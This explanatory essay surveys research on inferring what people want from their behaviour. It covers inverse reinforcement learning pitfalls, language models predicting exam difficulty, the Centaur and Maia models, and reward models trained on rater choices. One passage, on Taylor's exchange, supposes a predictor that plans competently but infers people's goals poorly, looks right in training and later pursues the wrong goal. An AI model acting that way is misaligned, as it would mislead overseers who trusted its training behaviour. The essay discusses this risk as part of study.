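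Mindermann and Armstrong say that the claim that the sensible pair is longer is a conjecture, and one critic disputed it. The critic suggested that the shortest program for her behaviour might work by representing what she wants and how she pursues it. The million bits would then already include the sensible pair, and the empty pair would be slightly longer. The critic added that the argument would equally undermine physics, since one could "explain" the history of the universe with an empty starting state and a law that lists everything that happens.

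Armstrong answered that a sensible pair yields both a person's behaviour and how far each action falls short of what the person wants. A program that yields both should be longer than one that yields only behaviour, unless there is a simple way to calculate the shortfalls from the behaviour, and nobody has found one. Another participant pointed out that simplicity works well for predicting behaviour, just as it does for predicting physical events, but separating wants from mistakes is an additional task.

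The critic is right that nobody has measured these lengths. But even if he is also right about the shortest program, the sensible pair would be shorter than its mirror image by only two minus signs. A difference of a few bits can depend on the choice of programming language, so simplicity would be very weak evidence that the woman wants rest rather than exhaustion.

### How people manage it

People nevertheless infer each other's goals constantly, and they often agree. Anyone who sees a man running after a departing bus assumes that he wants to catch it. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a small set of them, with enough data, would make it possible to infer the rest.

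Armstrong later suggested that the assumptions come from people having similar brains and using much the same mental processes to understand themselves as to understand others. When a friend says that you seem to want to leave the party, and you agree, your judgements match partly because your brains are similar.

This explains how language models could acquire good everyday knowledge of human values without contradicting the theorem. They learn from an enormous amount of text in which people explain, excuse and criticise what other people do, and those explanations contain the normative assumptions.

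Armstrong expects assumptions acquired in this way to work poorly in unfamiliar situations. His example is a programmer who trains a filter to detect clickbait. The programmer collects headlines that people click on but wouldn't really want to read, then adjusts the filter until its classifications look right. Both steps build the programmer's own sense of what readers want into the filter. That is fine for headlines similar to those collected and readers similar to the programmer, but an AI that transforms the world could create situations in which nobody's intuitions are reliable.

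### What the person could have done

Nearly everybody assumes that people can only choose what they are able to do. A reader of Christiano's essay imagined someone who will be shot in the foot unless he correctly says whether some distant digit of pi is even. He gets it wrong. An observer who assumes that people always choose what is best for them will conclude that he wanted to be shot, while anyone else will conclude that he couldn't work out the digit.

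Inferences about what people value therefore depend partly on predictions of what they can do. In an essay on the pitfalls of inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans warn that an observer who overestimates what someone can do may infer that the person strongly wants not to do it.

Suppose a nurse is wondering whether a patient who hasn't pressed the call button wants help. Before the silence, the nurse puts the chance that the patient wants help at 0.8. A patient who wants help and is able to press will do so with probability 0.9, and a patient who doesn't want help won't press. If the chance that the patient is able to press is 0.95, the probability of silence from someone who wants help is 1 − 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.145. The probability that the patient wants help, given the silence, is then

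(0.8 × 0.145) / (0.8 × 0.145 + 0.2 × 1) ≈ 0.37.

If the patient has just had a stroke and has only a 0.5 chance of being able to press the button, the probability that they stay silent when they want help is 0.55. The same calculation then gives a 0.69 probability that a silent patient wants help. The nurse has seen the same behaviour in both cases, but should probably go to the bedside if the patient has had a stroke.

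Watching for longer doesn't remove the difference. Suppose the patient's wishes and abilities stay the same all night, and an able patient who wants help has an independent 0.9 chance of pressing the button each hour. After many silent hours, the nurse's estimate of the chance that the patient wants help will approach 0.17 if the nurse started with a 0.95 chance that the patient could press the button, and 0.67 if the nurse started with 0.5. Asking the patient to press the button once as a test would be much more useful. If the patient can, the estimate after the first silent hour is 0.29, and if the patient can't, it stays at 0.8.

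Even after the successful test, the nurse still depends on the figure of 0.9, which describes how patients act on a wish for help. A hospital could estimate it only from patients whose wishes it already knew, probably because someone had asked them. Knowing exactly what people can do removes one source of error in judging what they want, but it isn't enough to determine it.

Someone may also fail to choose an option because she never noticed it. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger packet will conclude that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

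Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in simulations. A simulated person had to show a robot a good route across a grid that contained lava, and considered only routes that ended at the goal square. The best of these was long and crossed some lava. The robot assumed that the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so it drew badly wrong conclusions about the person's priorities. But when the researchers chose the options at random, the typical error didn't change what the robot did, and some errors helped. The worst results came when the best option was one that only the robot thought was available, and the person and the robot each also had options that the other lacked. In the extreme case, the robot became confident of the opposite of what the person wanted.

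### Wrong theories that predict well

Steinhardt and Evans describe a case in which the observer knows exactly what someone can do and still gets her wishes wrong. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she can either relax or work, which lowers her utility by 1. If she works, she later receives a reward, and the observer must infer how much it matters to her. A fully rational Alice would do the task on the first day or never, because waiting only makes the reward slightly smaller. Alice instead leaves it until the ninth day.

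Steinhardt and Evans ran inverse reinforcement learning on her choices with two models. The first assumed that she was rational apart from random noise. After she had relaxed for six days, this model assigned a very high probability to the hypothesis that the task wasn't worth the effort to her. When she finished the task on the last day, that probability returned roughly to its starting value, because noise now seemed the best explanation of her choices over all nine days.

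The second model allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give too much weight to the immediate present. Suppose Alice divides the value of anything *t* days away by 1 + *t*, the work is worth −1 to her, and a reward worth 20 arrives ten days after she does it. Working today is worth 20/11 − 1 = 0.82 to her, and working tomorrow is worth 20/12 − 1/2 = 1.17, so she waits. She makes the same calculation each day until the ninth, when she can't wait any longer. Working is still worth 0.82, which is better than nothing, so she works. She cared about the task all along, and the second model never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

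In their other example, someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. A model in which she enjoys boring work will predict her actions correctly on 99% of the days. A model that represents her goal could in principle get 100%, but if it is slightly wrong about how she pursues the goal and gets two days wrong, it will score 98%. Anyone who selects models by accuracy will then choose the one that is completely wrong about what she wants.

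The error would show if a shortcut to the goal appeared. She would take it, but the model in which she enjoys boring work would predict that she carries on. The remedy seems to be to test predictions in more varied situations, or to look more closely at how she works. Steinhardt and Evans are cautious about the second idea because simple models sometimes do better even on detailed predictions. For years, language models that treated a sentence as a chain of words predicted text better than ones with grammatical structure built in.

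Observing people in more varied situations may not reveal what they value. Suppose Bob, a long-term smoker, would go on smoking even if a perfectly effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or convinced that he would relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking accurately predicts his behaviour in many situations, including ones that never occur. Most of us would still hesitate to accept it, because we know something about addiction. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that "Predicting human actions is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning human values." It isn't necessary because a friend could learn that Bob wishes he didn't smoke without being able to predict when he will light his next cigarette.

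### How much harm a slightly wrong model does

No model of human error will ever be perfect, so it matters whether small flaws in the model cause small or large mistakes about what people want. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that both are possible. When actions can vary continuously, any set of observations could come from a person who fits the observer's model almost exactly but whose wants the observer gets badly wrong. This person would have to depart from the model in precisely the actions the observer happened to see, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

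Their more hopeful theorem needs an extra condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate even more rewarding never makes her switch to vanilla. If *θ* stands for the numbers that define the true reward and *θ̃* for the inferred ones, then on average

‖*θ̃* − *θ*‖² ≤ (2/*c*) × *D*.

Here *D* measures how far the person's real behaviour differs from the behaviour the observer's model predicts for someone with her true wants. The constant *c* measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving *D* halves the bound on the error.

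Hong and colleagues also had ten people play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers made their model of the players more accurate, the pad position they inferred came closer to the true one, with no sudden failures.

Skalse and Abate object to several of the theorem's assumptions, including that a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. They also object to measuring error by the numerical distance between rewards. A reward of 0.001 for sleep is close to a reward of −0.001, but an assistant would help the woman sleep under the first and keep her awake under the second. Using a measure based on how rewards rank possible ways of behaving, Skalse and Abate found that very mild errors in the assumed model can lead to very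 large errors in the inferred reward.

The hopeful theorem is also hard to apply in practice, because calculating *D* requires knowing what the person truly wants. Hong and colleagues knew this because they had placed the landing pad themselves, and its position was the only thing to infer. Nobody can check whether *D* is small for the woman with the phone. Predicting her behaviour accurately doesn't show that it is, because a model that is wrong about both her wants and her mistakes can still predict her behaviour perfectly.

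### Fitting wants and mistakes together

Some researchers try to use the same behaviour to estimate both people's biases and what they want. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) looks for the attentional biases that make the observed actions most probable. It notes that such estimates are possible in principle, given enough data and an accurate model of how the behaviour arises, but that it is unclear when they work in practice.

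Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, showed that some biases can't be identified by any amount of passive observation. They consider someone who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results, while an observer sees only the choices. For example, a diner might remember half of her bad meals as good ones. She will think a restaurant where 60% of meals are good has 80% good meals, and one with 40% has 70%. She will choose restaurants exactly as someone with a perfect memory would in a town where the true figures were 80% and 70%. An observer who sees only her choices can do no better than guess which of the two diners she is.

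Biechy and colleagues found that interfering can also help detect confirmation bias. In their model, people with this bias discount bad results from options they already rate highly. If the observer arranges a long enough run of bad meals at a diner's favourite restaurant, an unbiased diner will stop going, but a sufficiently confident biased diner will keep coming back. The method doesn't work for a diner who recognises every bad meal but overlooks some good ones, because she judges the arranged meals as an unbiased diner would. It also requires deliberately giving people bad meals. It is still not known whether observation alone could detect confirmation bias.

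The most direct test so far is *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026), which assigned preferences to its subjects. It gave three language models 24 personas that specified how much weight to put on the model's own earnings, its partner's earnings, inequality and the environment. The models then played three games in which these aims conflict, such as deciding how much to take from a shared resource that can run out. The study used their choices to estimate their preferences together with several kinds of error, including short-sighted planning, a tendency to repeat the last move, and occasional random choices.

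The estimates broadly matched the instructions. Intended and estimated preferences correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 in the three games, excluding one persona that gave no weight to any of these aims and so had no balance of priorities to estimate. The estimates were less accurate for finer distinctions. Personas told to give earnings a weight of one third had an average estimate of 0.47, and those told to give them one half had an average of 0.48. Fitting preferences and errors together also predicted new choices better than assuming that the models planned perfectly. A model of behaviour fitted in one game usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as an ideal planner given the instructions.

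These results are encouraging, but they depend on assumptions of the kind that Mindermann and Armstrong say are needed. Abels and colleagues allow an agent to choose carelessly but not to act systematically against its preferences, because the number that measures how closely its choices follow its preferences can't fall below zero. They therefore exclude the planner that always picks the worst option before they see any data. Their starting assumptions also favour good planning over error.

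The remaining discrepancies are also hard to interpret. Personas told to care only about the environment received average environmental weights of 0.88 and 0.99 in two of the games, but 0.42 in the shared-resource game. The language models may have followed their instructions less closely in that game, or the method may have counted poor planning as a lack of concern. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't uniquely separate preferences from decision-making. When the method is applied to people, researchers have no written instructions to compare the estimates with.

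### Answers that are already in the table

Christiano's complete table also lists what the woman would say if someone asked her what she wants. One participant in the debate over Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem thought such answers should rule out the absurd pairs, since people say things like "if I were more rational, I'd be exercising now". Armstrong replied that a statement is just another piece of behaviour. A woman with the mirror-image wants and the mirror-image planner would say the same words. An observer who treats those words as evidence has to assume that people tend to tell the truth about what they want.

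Most of us would grant that assumption, with exceptions. People conceal some desires from others, and perhaps some from themselves. A reader of Christiano's essay imagined a desire that never affects anything a person does or says. Even the complete table would contain no trace of it. Another reader doubted that it should count as a goal at all.

Steinhardt and Evans mention a more demanding assumption, that people's choices are a better guide to their values when they have spent longer thinking, consulted experts or tried out the options. If that is right, a perfect model of behaviour would reveal considered endorsement, because what someone would say after a given process of reflection is itself behaviour. But the table would have a separate entry for each process of reflection, and if the woman's verdicts disagreed, the assistant's builder would have to choose which one to use. Some researchers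 accept this and propose designs that try to predict or guide people's reflection without inferring a hidden set of goals.

No real system has anything close to the whole table. Researchers can most easily check the entries about what people can do and what they do on ordinary days.

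## How well do AI systems predict what people can do and will do?

Exam boards regularly have to predict how many candidates will get a new question right before it can count towards anyone's mark. They usually do this by including the question, unscored, in a real exam, which is slow and expensive and shows candidates questions that the board would rather keep secret. Researchers have tested many language models to see whether they can judge difficulty from the text alone, which would save much of this trouble. Exams are well suited to testing predictions of ability because candidates have a strong reason to try and all work under much the same conditions.

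### How hard will people find this question?

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues asked 21 language models to estimate the difficulty of exam questions. Each model saw the question, the options and the correct answer. The questions came from the US medical licensing exam (667), a Cambridge English reading test (793), and the two parts of the SAT, a US college admission test (1,338 on reading and writing, 1,385 on maths). The ground truth came from real candidates, including more than 300 medical students who had answered each medical question.

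The table gives the rank correlation between some models' estimates and the candidates' results. The last column shows how many questions each model got right when Li and colleagues hid the answers.

| Model | Medical | Cambridge | SAT reading and writing | SAT maths | Average | Questions solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 95% |
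| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 87% |
| Llama2-7B | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 43% |
| Average of all 21 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 82% |

GPT-4.1 had the highest average. If difficulties roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.44 means picking the harder of two random questions about 65% of the time, and 0.28 means about 59%. Noise in the measured success rates probably explains little of the shortfall, because with 300 students the measured rate is typically within three percentage points of the true one.

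The models also overestimated the students, because their estimates clustered towards the easy end. Their estimates matched one another more closely than they matched the students' results, especially among the stronger models. Averaging doesn't cancel out errors that the models share. On SAT maths, averaging the best 14 models' estimates raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.66, but adding weaker models then lowered it. On the medical questions, averaging lowered the correlation from the start.

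Li and colleagues got better predictions from nearly every model by averaging four estimates: one with no role, and one each in the role of a weak, an average and a strong student. Compared with the no-role estimate, averaging raised GPT-5 from 0.34 to 0.47 and GPT-4.1 from 0.44 to 0.51, whereas any single role helped or hurt unpredictably. Li and colleagues think averaging worked because random errors cancelled, and doubt that the models had successfully imitated students. Averaging may also have helped by producing a finer score. The SAT questions carry only three labels (easy, medium and hard), and a model that rates most of them easy can hardly rank them from a single estimate.

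### The curse of knowledge

Systems that can solve nearly every question are poor at judging which ones people fail, and Li and colleagues attribute this to a "curse of knowledge". One way to judge a question's difficulty is to try it and notice where you hesitate or go wrong, but a solver who finds every question trivial learns nothing from trying. More than 90% of the models solved 70% of the medical questions in the hardest third for students.

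Telling a model to play a weaker student typically changed its own score by less than one percentage point. GPT-5 scored 97.8% on SAT reading and writing when playing a weak student and 97.6% without a role. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites similar results from a US national school assessment, where strong models answered like pupils in the 95th to 99th percentile.

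The models' estimates were also only weakly related to their own mistakes. When Li and colleagues used the estimates to identify the questions each model got wrong, the average AUC was 0.56, barely better than guessing.

Still, the table doesn't show that better solvers are worse judges. Llama2-7B failed more than half the questions, and its estimates were nearly useless. GPT-5 was the best judge of the 21 models on the medical questions. A model apparently needs enough knowledge to see what a question requires, and the curse of knowledge, if it is real, affects only models above that level.

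The evidence on newer models is mixed. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), by a team that overlaps with Li's, tested several on reading and writing questions for college admission. GPT-5.4 labelled 57% of the hard questions easy and only 5% of them hard. Its rank correlation was 0.40, against 0.50 for the older GPT-4.1. But GPT-4.1 rose to 0.60 when Wang and colleagues turned off the randomness in its answers, and the test had only 217 questions, so a gap of 0.1 between two models is weak evidence that one is better.

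The models' difficulty estimates tend to be off more in their overall level than in their order. GPT-5 labelled no question hard, yet its rank correlation was 0.46, nearly as high as GPT-4.1's under the same settings. A handful of real results would correct a consistent bias like this. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026), a study of Brazil's national school-leaving exam, warns that a model may also get the average difficulty about right but put the questions in the wrong order.

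Newer models do seem to have improved at predicting the difficulty of medical questions. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to rate the difficulty of 201 of the questions that Li and colleagues used. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.44 with the students' results, compared with 0.25 for the winner of a 2024 competition on the same questions. On an exam for physician assistants, the correlation was 0.49.

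Xiong and colleagues also found that models judge difficulty better when they compare questions. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, had a correlation of 0.35 when it rated each medical question separately. When it repeatedly chose the harder of two questions, and a statistical model turned those choices into a ranking, the correlation was 0.42. The instructions hardly described how good the candidates were, which matters for an absolute rating but much less for a comparison.

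### Where machines and people fail together

Two other studies found that better models match human difficulty more closely, which at first seems to contradict the curse of knowledge.

Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, used the *New York Times* Spelling Bee, in which players make words from seven letters and must include the central one. For 58 puzzles, they compared how often people missed each word with how often language models did, using results from 10,000 players per puzzle. The correlation was about 0.3 for four open models of different sizes. It was 0.41 for GPT-5-mini and 0.42 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which also found far more of the words. One odd exception was "data", which about 91% of players found and 94% of the model configurations missed. The players' results measure ability less purely than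 exam results do, because the site offers hints and someone who missed a word may have stopped looking.

In *LEVANTE-bench* (2026), Tan, Cardinal and colleagues compared models that process both images and text with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The six tasks included vocabulary, maths and mentally rotating shapes. Larger models matched the children more closely on which tasks were hard. Within a task, models and children matched only weakly on which questions were hard. For instance, children did relatively better on addition, and models on fractions. In maths, sentence understanding and reasoning about other people's beliefs, the smallest models made errors most like those of less able children, while larger models' errors resembled those of more able children.

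Both studies compared where machines fail with where people fail, and neither asked a model to forecast anything. Weak models fail for many reasons peculiar to machines, so as models improve, their remaining failures can look more human. This can continue only while there are failures to compare. GPT-5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got every scored maths question in LEVANTE-bench right, so Tan and colleagues could not calculate a correlation for them. The two findings are therefore compatible, and they suggest a system's mistakes are a temporary source of information about human ability.

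### What real answers add

A system can also learn where people fail from data on real people. Wang and colleagues trained ConvBERT, a very small language model by current standards, on questions labelled with their real difficulty. It reached a correlation of 0.63 with only about 1,000 training questions, slightly above the best result for GPT-4.1 and well above GPT-5.4. Real data helped less on the medical questions. Xiong and colleagues trained a predictor that combined several open models' judgements and answers with simple features such as question length, but it only matched Claude Opus 5.

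Simulation can work much better than Li's results suggest, at least in school maths. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had open models play classrooms of pupils with different proficiency levels, then estimated each question's difficulty from the simulated answers. The estimates' correlations with real US results reached 0.75 for fourth grade, 0.76 for eighth and 0.82 for twelfth. These are the best figures from a range of set-ups, so an exam board using the method on a new exam should expect lower correlations. Models that were weaker at maths gave better predictions, as the curse of knowledge would imply.

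So far the predictions concern groups. To predict whether a particular person will succeed, test designers often use the Rasch model, which describes each person by an ability *θ* and each question by a difficulty *β*:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* − *β*))).

A child with *θ* = 1 has a 73% chance on a question with *β* = 0 and a 27% chance on one with *β* = 2. The model estimates *β* from other people's answers and *θ* from the child's answers to other questions. Tan and colleagues used models of this kind to estimate how children would have done on questions they never saw. The method requires no understanding of fractions or children. Prediction is much harder for a language model given only a new question, because it must guess *β* without anyone's answers.

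### Predicting success and producing the solution

A teacher can be confident that her best pupil will prove a theorem without knowing a proof herself. The Rasch model makes the same forecast from only two numbers, the pupil's ability and the problem's difficulty. To predict what the pupil will write, the teacher would have to find the same proof the pupil would.

The alignment researcher Jessica Taylor explored this difference in an online exchange that touched on one of Christiano's proposals. She discussed whether designers must understand planning before they can build a system that predicts people who plan. Taylor was reconstructing an argument by Nate Soares that did not fully convince her.

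One argument is that a system predicting a person will probably work out what she is trying to achieve and then plan towards the same goal itself, because simulating her brain particle by particle would take too much computation. Suppose she answers a complicated maths question by breaking it into pieces. To predict her answer, the system may have to break up the question too, and it will do badly if it chooses unhelpful pieces. Recognising familiar patterns might be enough to predict the result of a minute's thinking. But a system that can predict the result of two weeks' thinking must be at least as competent a planner as she is, even if its intermediate steps are different.

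Another participant replied that a model far simpler than a whole brain predicts most of what a person does, and that a learning system could pick up planning from examples, much as a weather forecaster needs no built-in faculty for weather. Taylor accepted that this could happen without anyone understanding how the system plans, which was part of her worry. She thought a very accurate predictor would be safe but a fairly accurate one might not be, because it might be very good at planning and mediocre at inferring people's goals. Its predictions could look right in training, and later it could output a competent plan for the wrong goal.

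Another reply was that training would remove such flaws. If a predictor reasons badly in some way, a close variant that reasons better will also predict better, and training will eventually select it. This works once the data includes cases where the two make different predictions. When the predictions are about weeks of someone's thinking, such cases may be rare and slow to collect.

The exchange took place before today's language models, which often have the planning skill that Taylor described. These models instead have trouble predicting people less skilled than themselves. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), models wrote faulty programs like those students might write. The errors that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced were less like real students' errors on problems that students found harder, while the match for Claude Sonnet 4 stayed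 fairly steady. *MCQ Difficulty Prediction via Modeling Learner Heterogeneity Using Data-Driven Cognitive Profiling* (2026) cites a similar finding, that the wrong options language models write for multiple-choice questions make mathematical sense but don't reflect students' misconceptions. The study therefore builds its simulated students from patterns in real students' answers.

Predicting what someone would endorse after reflection is closer to the harder of these two tasks. Predicting that a woman will settle on some view after a week's thought is like predicting that a pupil will finish a proof, but predicting which view she will reach requires anticipating her reasoning, including any mistakes she wouldn't correct.

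### Centaur and the psychology laboratory

Predictions of behaviour can be checked against a lot of data, because psychologists have spent decades recording what people choose under controlled conditions. The most ambitious attempt to use this data is Centaur, a model published in 2025. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) describes how Centaur's developers further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on transcripts of 160 experiments, in which about 60,000 participants made more than ten million choices. The experiments covered memory, gambling, learning categories and planning several steps ahead, among other things.

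Each transcript records one participant's whole session, including the instructions, what the participant saw, what they chose and what happened next. Centaur predicts each choice from everything before it, so by the fiftieth trial it can use 49 of that person's earlier choices. Some of those choices show ability as well as preference, for example whether someone remembers an item from a list.

The developers scored Centaur by the probability it gave to each participant's actual choice. The usual measure is the negative logarithm of that probability, so lower scores are better. A probability of 0.5 scores 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 scores 0.11. They tested Centaur on participants whose data they had held back, on familiar experiments with a new cover story or an altered structure, and on kinds of task it had not been trained on. According to the critique *Centaur: A model without a theory*,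 Centaur predicted responses better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested how Centaur makes its predictions by removing information from the transcripts of four tasks on which it had done especially well. Without the instructions, Centaur still beat the specialised cognitive models on all four tasks. With only the sequence of choices left, it still beat them on two. Liu and Ding also replaced the instructions with an order to press J every time, whatever else the text contained. Centaur kept predicting ordinary human choices and again beat the cognitive models on all four tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate responses, and doesn't truly understand the instructions.

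The first two results support Liu and Ding better than the third does. The misleading transcript still showed a participant who often pressed something other than J, so anyone predicting that person's next choice should conclude that they are ignoring the order. A participant who had understood the order would press J, but Centaur had to predict the choices of the participant in the transcript. Its predictions also got worse under every change, so it was using the information that Liu and Ding removed. They say their results don't rule out the general approach.

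Da Pelo and colleagues tested whether Centaur's training on human choices was necessary. On a standard test of how people learn from reward, other language models given only a description of the task's structure fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and some differences were not statistically significant.

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur's success reveals little about which processes produce human choices. They praise the data set but describe Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour "sans cognition". A theory of the mind should exclude some results. For example, no serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, or to recall events more easily as time passes. Centaur, they argue, could learn to predict data showing these patterns as readily as real data.

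Centaur's developers had a partial answer in their own paper, which shows how researchers can use a model that contains no theory to find flaws in their theories. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. A language model generated a rule that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the best expert to break ties. This rule predicted choices much worse than Centaur did (181.7 against 72.5, on a measure where lower is better). The developers then examined the choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had missed, and found that in all of them people had followed a better expert against the majority. A revised rule that weighed both the number of positive ratings and the experts' reliability scored 71.7 and is easy to understand.

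Evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests that Centaur has learned more than response habits. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) tested it on nine studies of how programmers read code, a kind of task it had not been trained on. Centaur predicted the programmers' answers better than Llama in seven of them. Its average score was 1.63 against Llama's 1.85 (lower is better), so it typically gave the real answer about 25% more probability. Centaur's lead shrank when the researchers hid the code, but grew when they hid each programmer's earlier answers, because Llama had depended on those more. Its advantage came partly from predicting what form an answer would take and partly from making better use of the task.

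It may not matter whether Centaur has anything like human cognition if the goal is only to forecast choices in familiar experiments. It matters more for predicting choices in new situations or working out what people want, because a model can predict well even with a wrong account of why people act as they do.

### Ratings and moves in chess

Chess allows a closer comparison of ability and choice, because every serious player has a rating and websites store every move of billions of games. A forecaster who doesn't know how to play can predict results from the ratings, using almost the same formula as the Rasch model. A player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), counting a draw as half a point. For a 200-point advantage, the expected score is 0.76.

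Predicting a person's next chess move requires knowledge of both chess and people. Strong chess programs have the first, but they often choose moves that no ordinary player would find, and making them search less deeply weakens them without making their mistakes resemble human ones. In 2020, Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues released Maia, a program trained to predict the moves people make rather than to find the best ones. They built nine versions, each trained on games between players in a narrow rating band, and each was most accurate for players rated near its own band. Maia predicted about half of all moves correctly, more than conventional programs did at any strength. Its successor, Maia-2, uses a single model that takes both players' ratings as input.

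The figures of 0.76 and one half don't show that results are easier to predict than moves. A typical position offers around 30 legal moves, so random guessing would be right about 3% of the time, while a game has only three possible results. When two players are evenly rated, their ratings don't help predict who will win, but Maia can still predict many of their moves. Move prediction also has a ceiling on accuracy well below 100%, because players at the same level often choose different moves.

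Maia also shows how a program can avoid the curse of knowledge. A program trained on millions of club players' moves can learn which blunders they tend to make, while a program that is only stronger at chess is no better at predicting them.

### Is ability the easy case?

People who contrast ability with values often assume that ability is easier to predict, and it is at least easier to measure. A few hundred candidates can show how difficult a question is in the few minutes they take to answer it, and the answer key leaves little to dispute. Exam boards complain about the expense of this testing, but measuring considered endorsement would cost far more.

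Yet a language model given only the text of a question is modestly accurate at best in predicting how well people will do on it, except in a few favourable cases. Models that predict this poorly are often excellent at the tasks themselves. This weakens the competence argument's first premise, skill, because a system's own ability doesn't ensure that it can predict people's ability. Solving medical questions and knowing which ones medical students will fail are different skills, and progress in the first has brought only uneven progress in the second.

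Data about people improves the predictions most reliably. A few real results can correct a model that overrates everyone, and a one-line formula can forecast well given enough of a person's past answers. So the ease of checking what people can do makes ability easier to predict mainly when someone collects the results. Chatbot developers collect another kind of data on a much larger scale by asking people which of two answers they prefer.

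## What do reward models learn from people's ratings?

These choices come from chatbot users and from people whom AI companies pay to make them in bulk. Training a chatbot produces far more answers than people could read, so developers train a reward model on the choices and have it score the answers instead. A reward model only predicts approval, so it is a good test of how well skill at predicting ratings carries over to predicting what people would endorse.

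### From choices to scores

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two answers have scores *a* and *b*, the probability that a person will choose the first is

1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b*))).

This is the Rasch model again, with the rival answer's score in place of the question's difficulty.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot about his plan to open a bakery. One answer warns him that the rent would exceed his likely takings, and the other calls the plan inspired. A half-trained reward model scores the warning 1.2 and the praise 0.4, which implies a 69% chance that a rater will choose the warning. In training, the model's penalty, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice, the same measure that Centaur's developers used. The loss is 0.37 if the rater chooses the warning and 1.17 if the rater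 chooses the praise.

To lower the loss, the program widens the gap between the scores whenever a rater chooses the warning and narrows it whenever a rater chooses the praise. When the gap is 0.8, a choice of the praise changes it more than a choice of the warning, in the ratio 0.69 to 0.31, because the praise is the less expected choice. If 69% of raters choose the warning, the two effects cancel out and the gap stays at 0.8.

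The gap between two scores therefore reflects how many people prefer an answer, not how much it matters to them. If 70% of raters find a joke slightly better than a plain reply and the other 30% find it deeply hurtful, the joke still scores 0.85 higher. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, cite a proof that when raters differ in ways the data doesn't record, this training works like a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the others. The winner need not be the option that benefits people most on average. Wang and colleagues' reward model outputs a range of possible scores for each answer. Its helpfulness scores formed separate clusters for 38% of the answers on which raters nearly agreed, and for 63% of those that some raters scored high and others low.

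### How well reward models predict choices

Researchers test reward models on choices that were not in the training data, where guessing would be right half the time. On PPE Preference, a collection of real people's choices between chatbot answers, the models that Wang and colleagues list scored between 52% and 71%. The best of them came from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes a family of reward models trained on 26 million pairs. People labelled a small part of this data, and language models labelled or filtered the rest.

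A reward model's accuracy depends heavily on the test. The same Skywork model scored 94% on RewardBench, an older test of chat, safety and reasoning in which one answer is usually clearly better. Liu and colleagues also found that raising a model's RewardBench score from about 80% to over 90% did not consistently improve its results on newer tests. Another test, *RM-Bench*, includes hard pairs in which the wrong answer has the more attractive style. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), two reward models from the previous Skywork generation got only 42% and 49% of these pairs right, worse than guessing, while the best model of the new generation got 93.5%.

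Proprietary reward models can do better than public ones on ordinary preferences. *DualEval* (2026) compared one of each on 891 pairs for which people had picked a clear winner. On the maths pairs, the proprietary model was right 88% of the time and the public model 71%. On the other pairs, the proprietary model was right 72% to 74% of the time and the public model 57% to 66%.

Much of the shortfall comes from disagreement between raters. Wang and colleagues cite about 63% agreement on a widely used set of choices from Anthropic. *TaP* (2025), a study of automatically generated preference data, gives 60% to 75% as a common range and reports almost 80% among its own annotators. Disagreement varies with what raters are judging. In the MultiPref data set, at least two raters took opposite sides on the overall quality of 46% of the pairs, but all raters agreed about harmlessness in 87% of cases.

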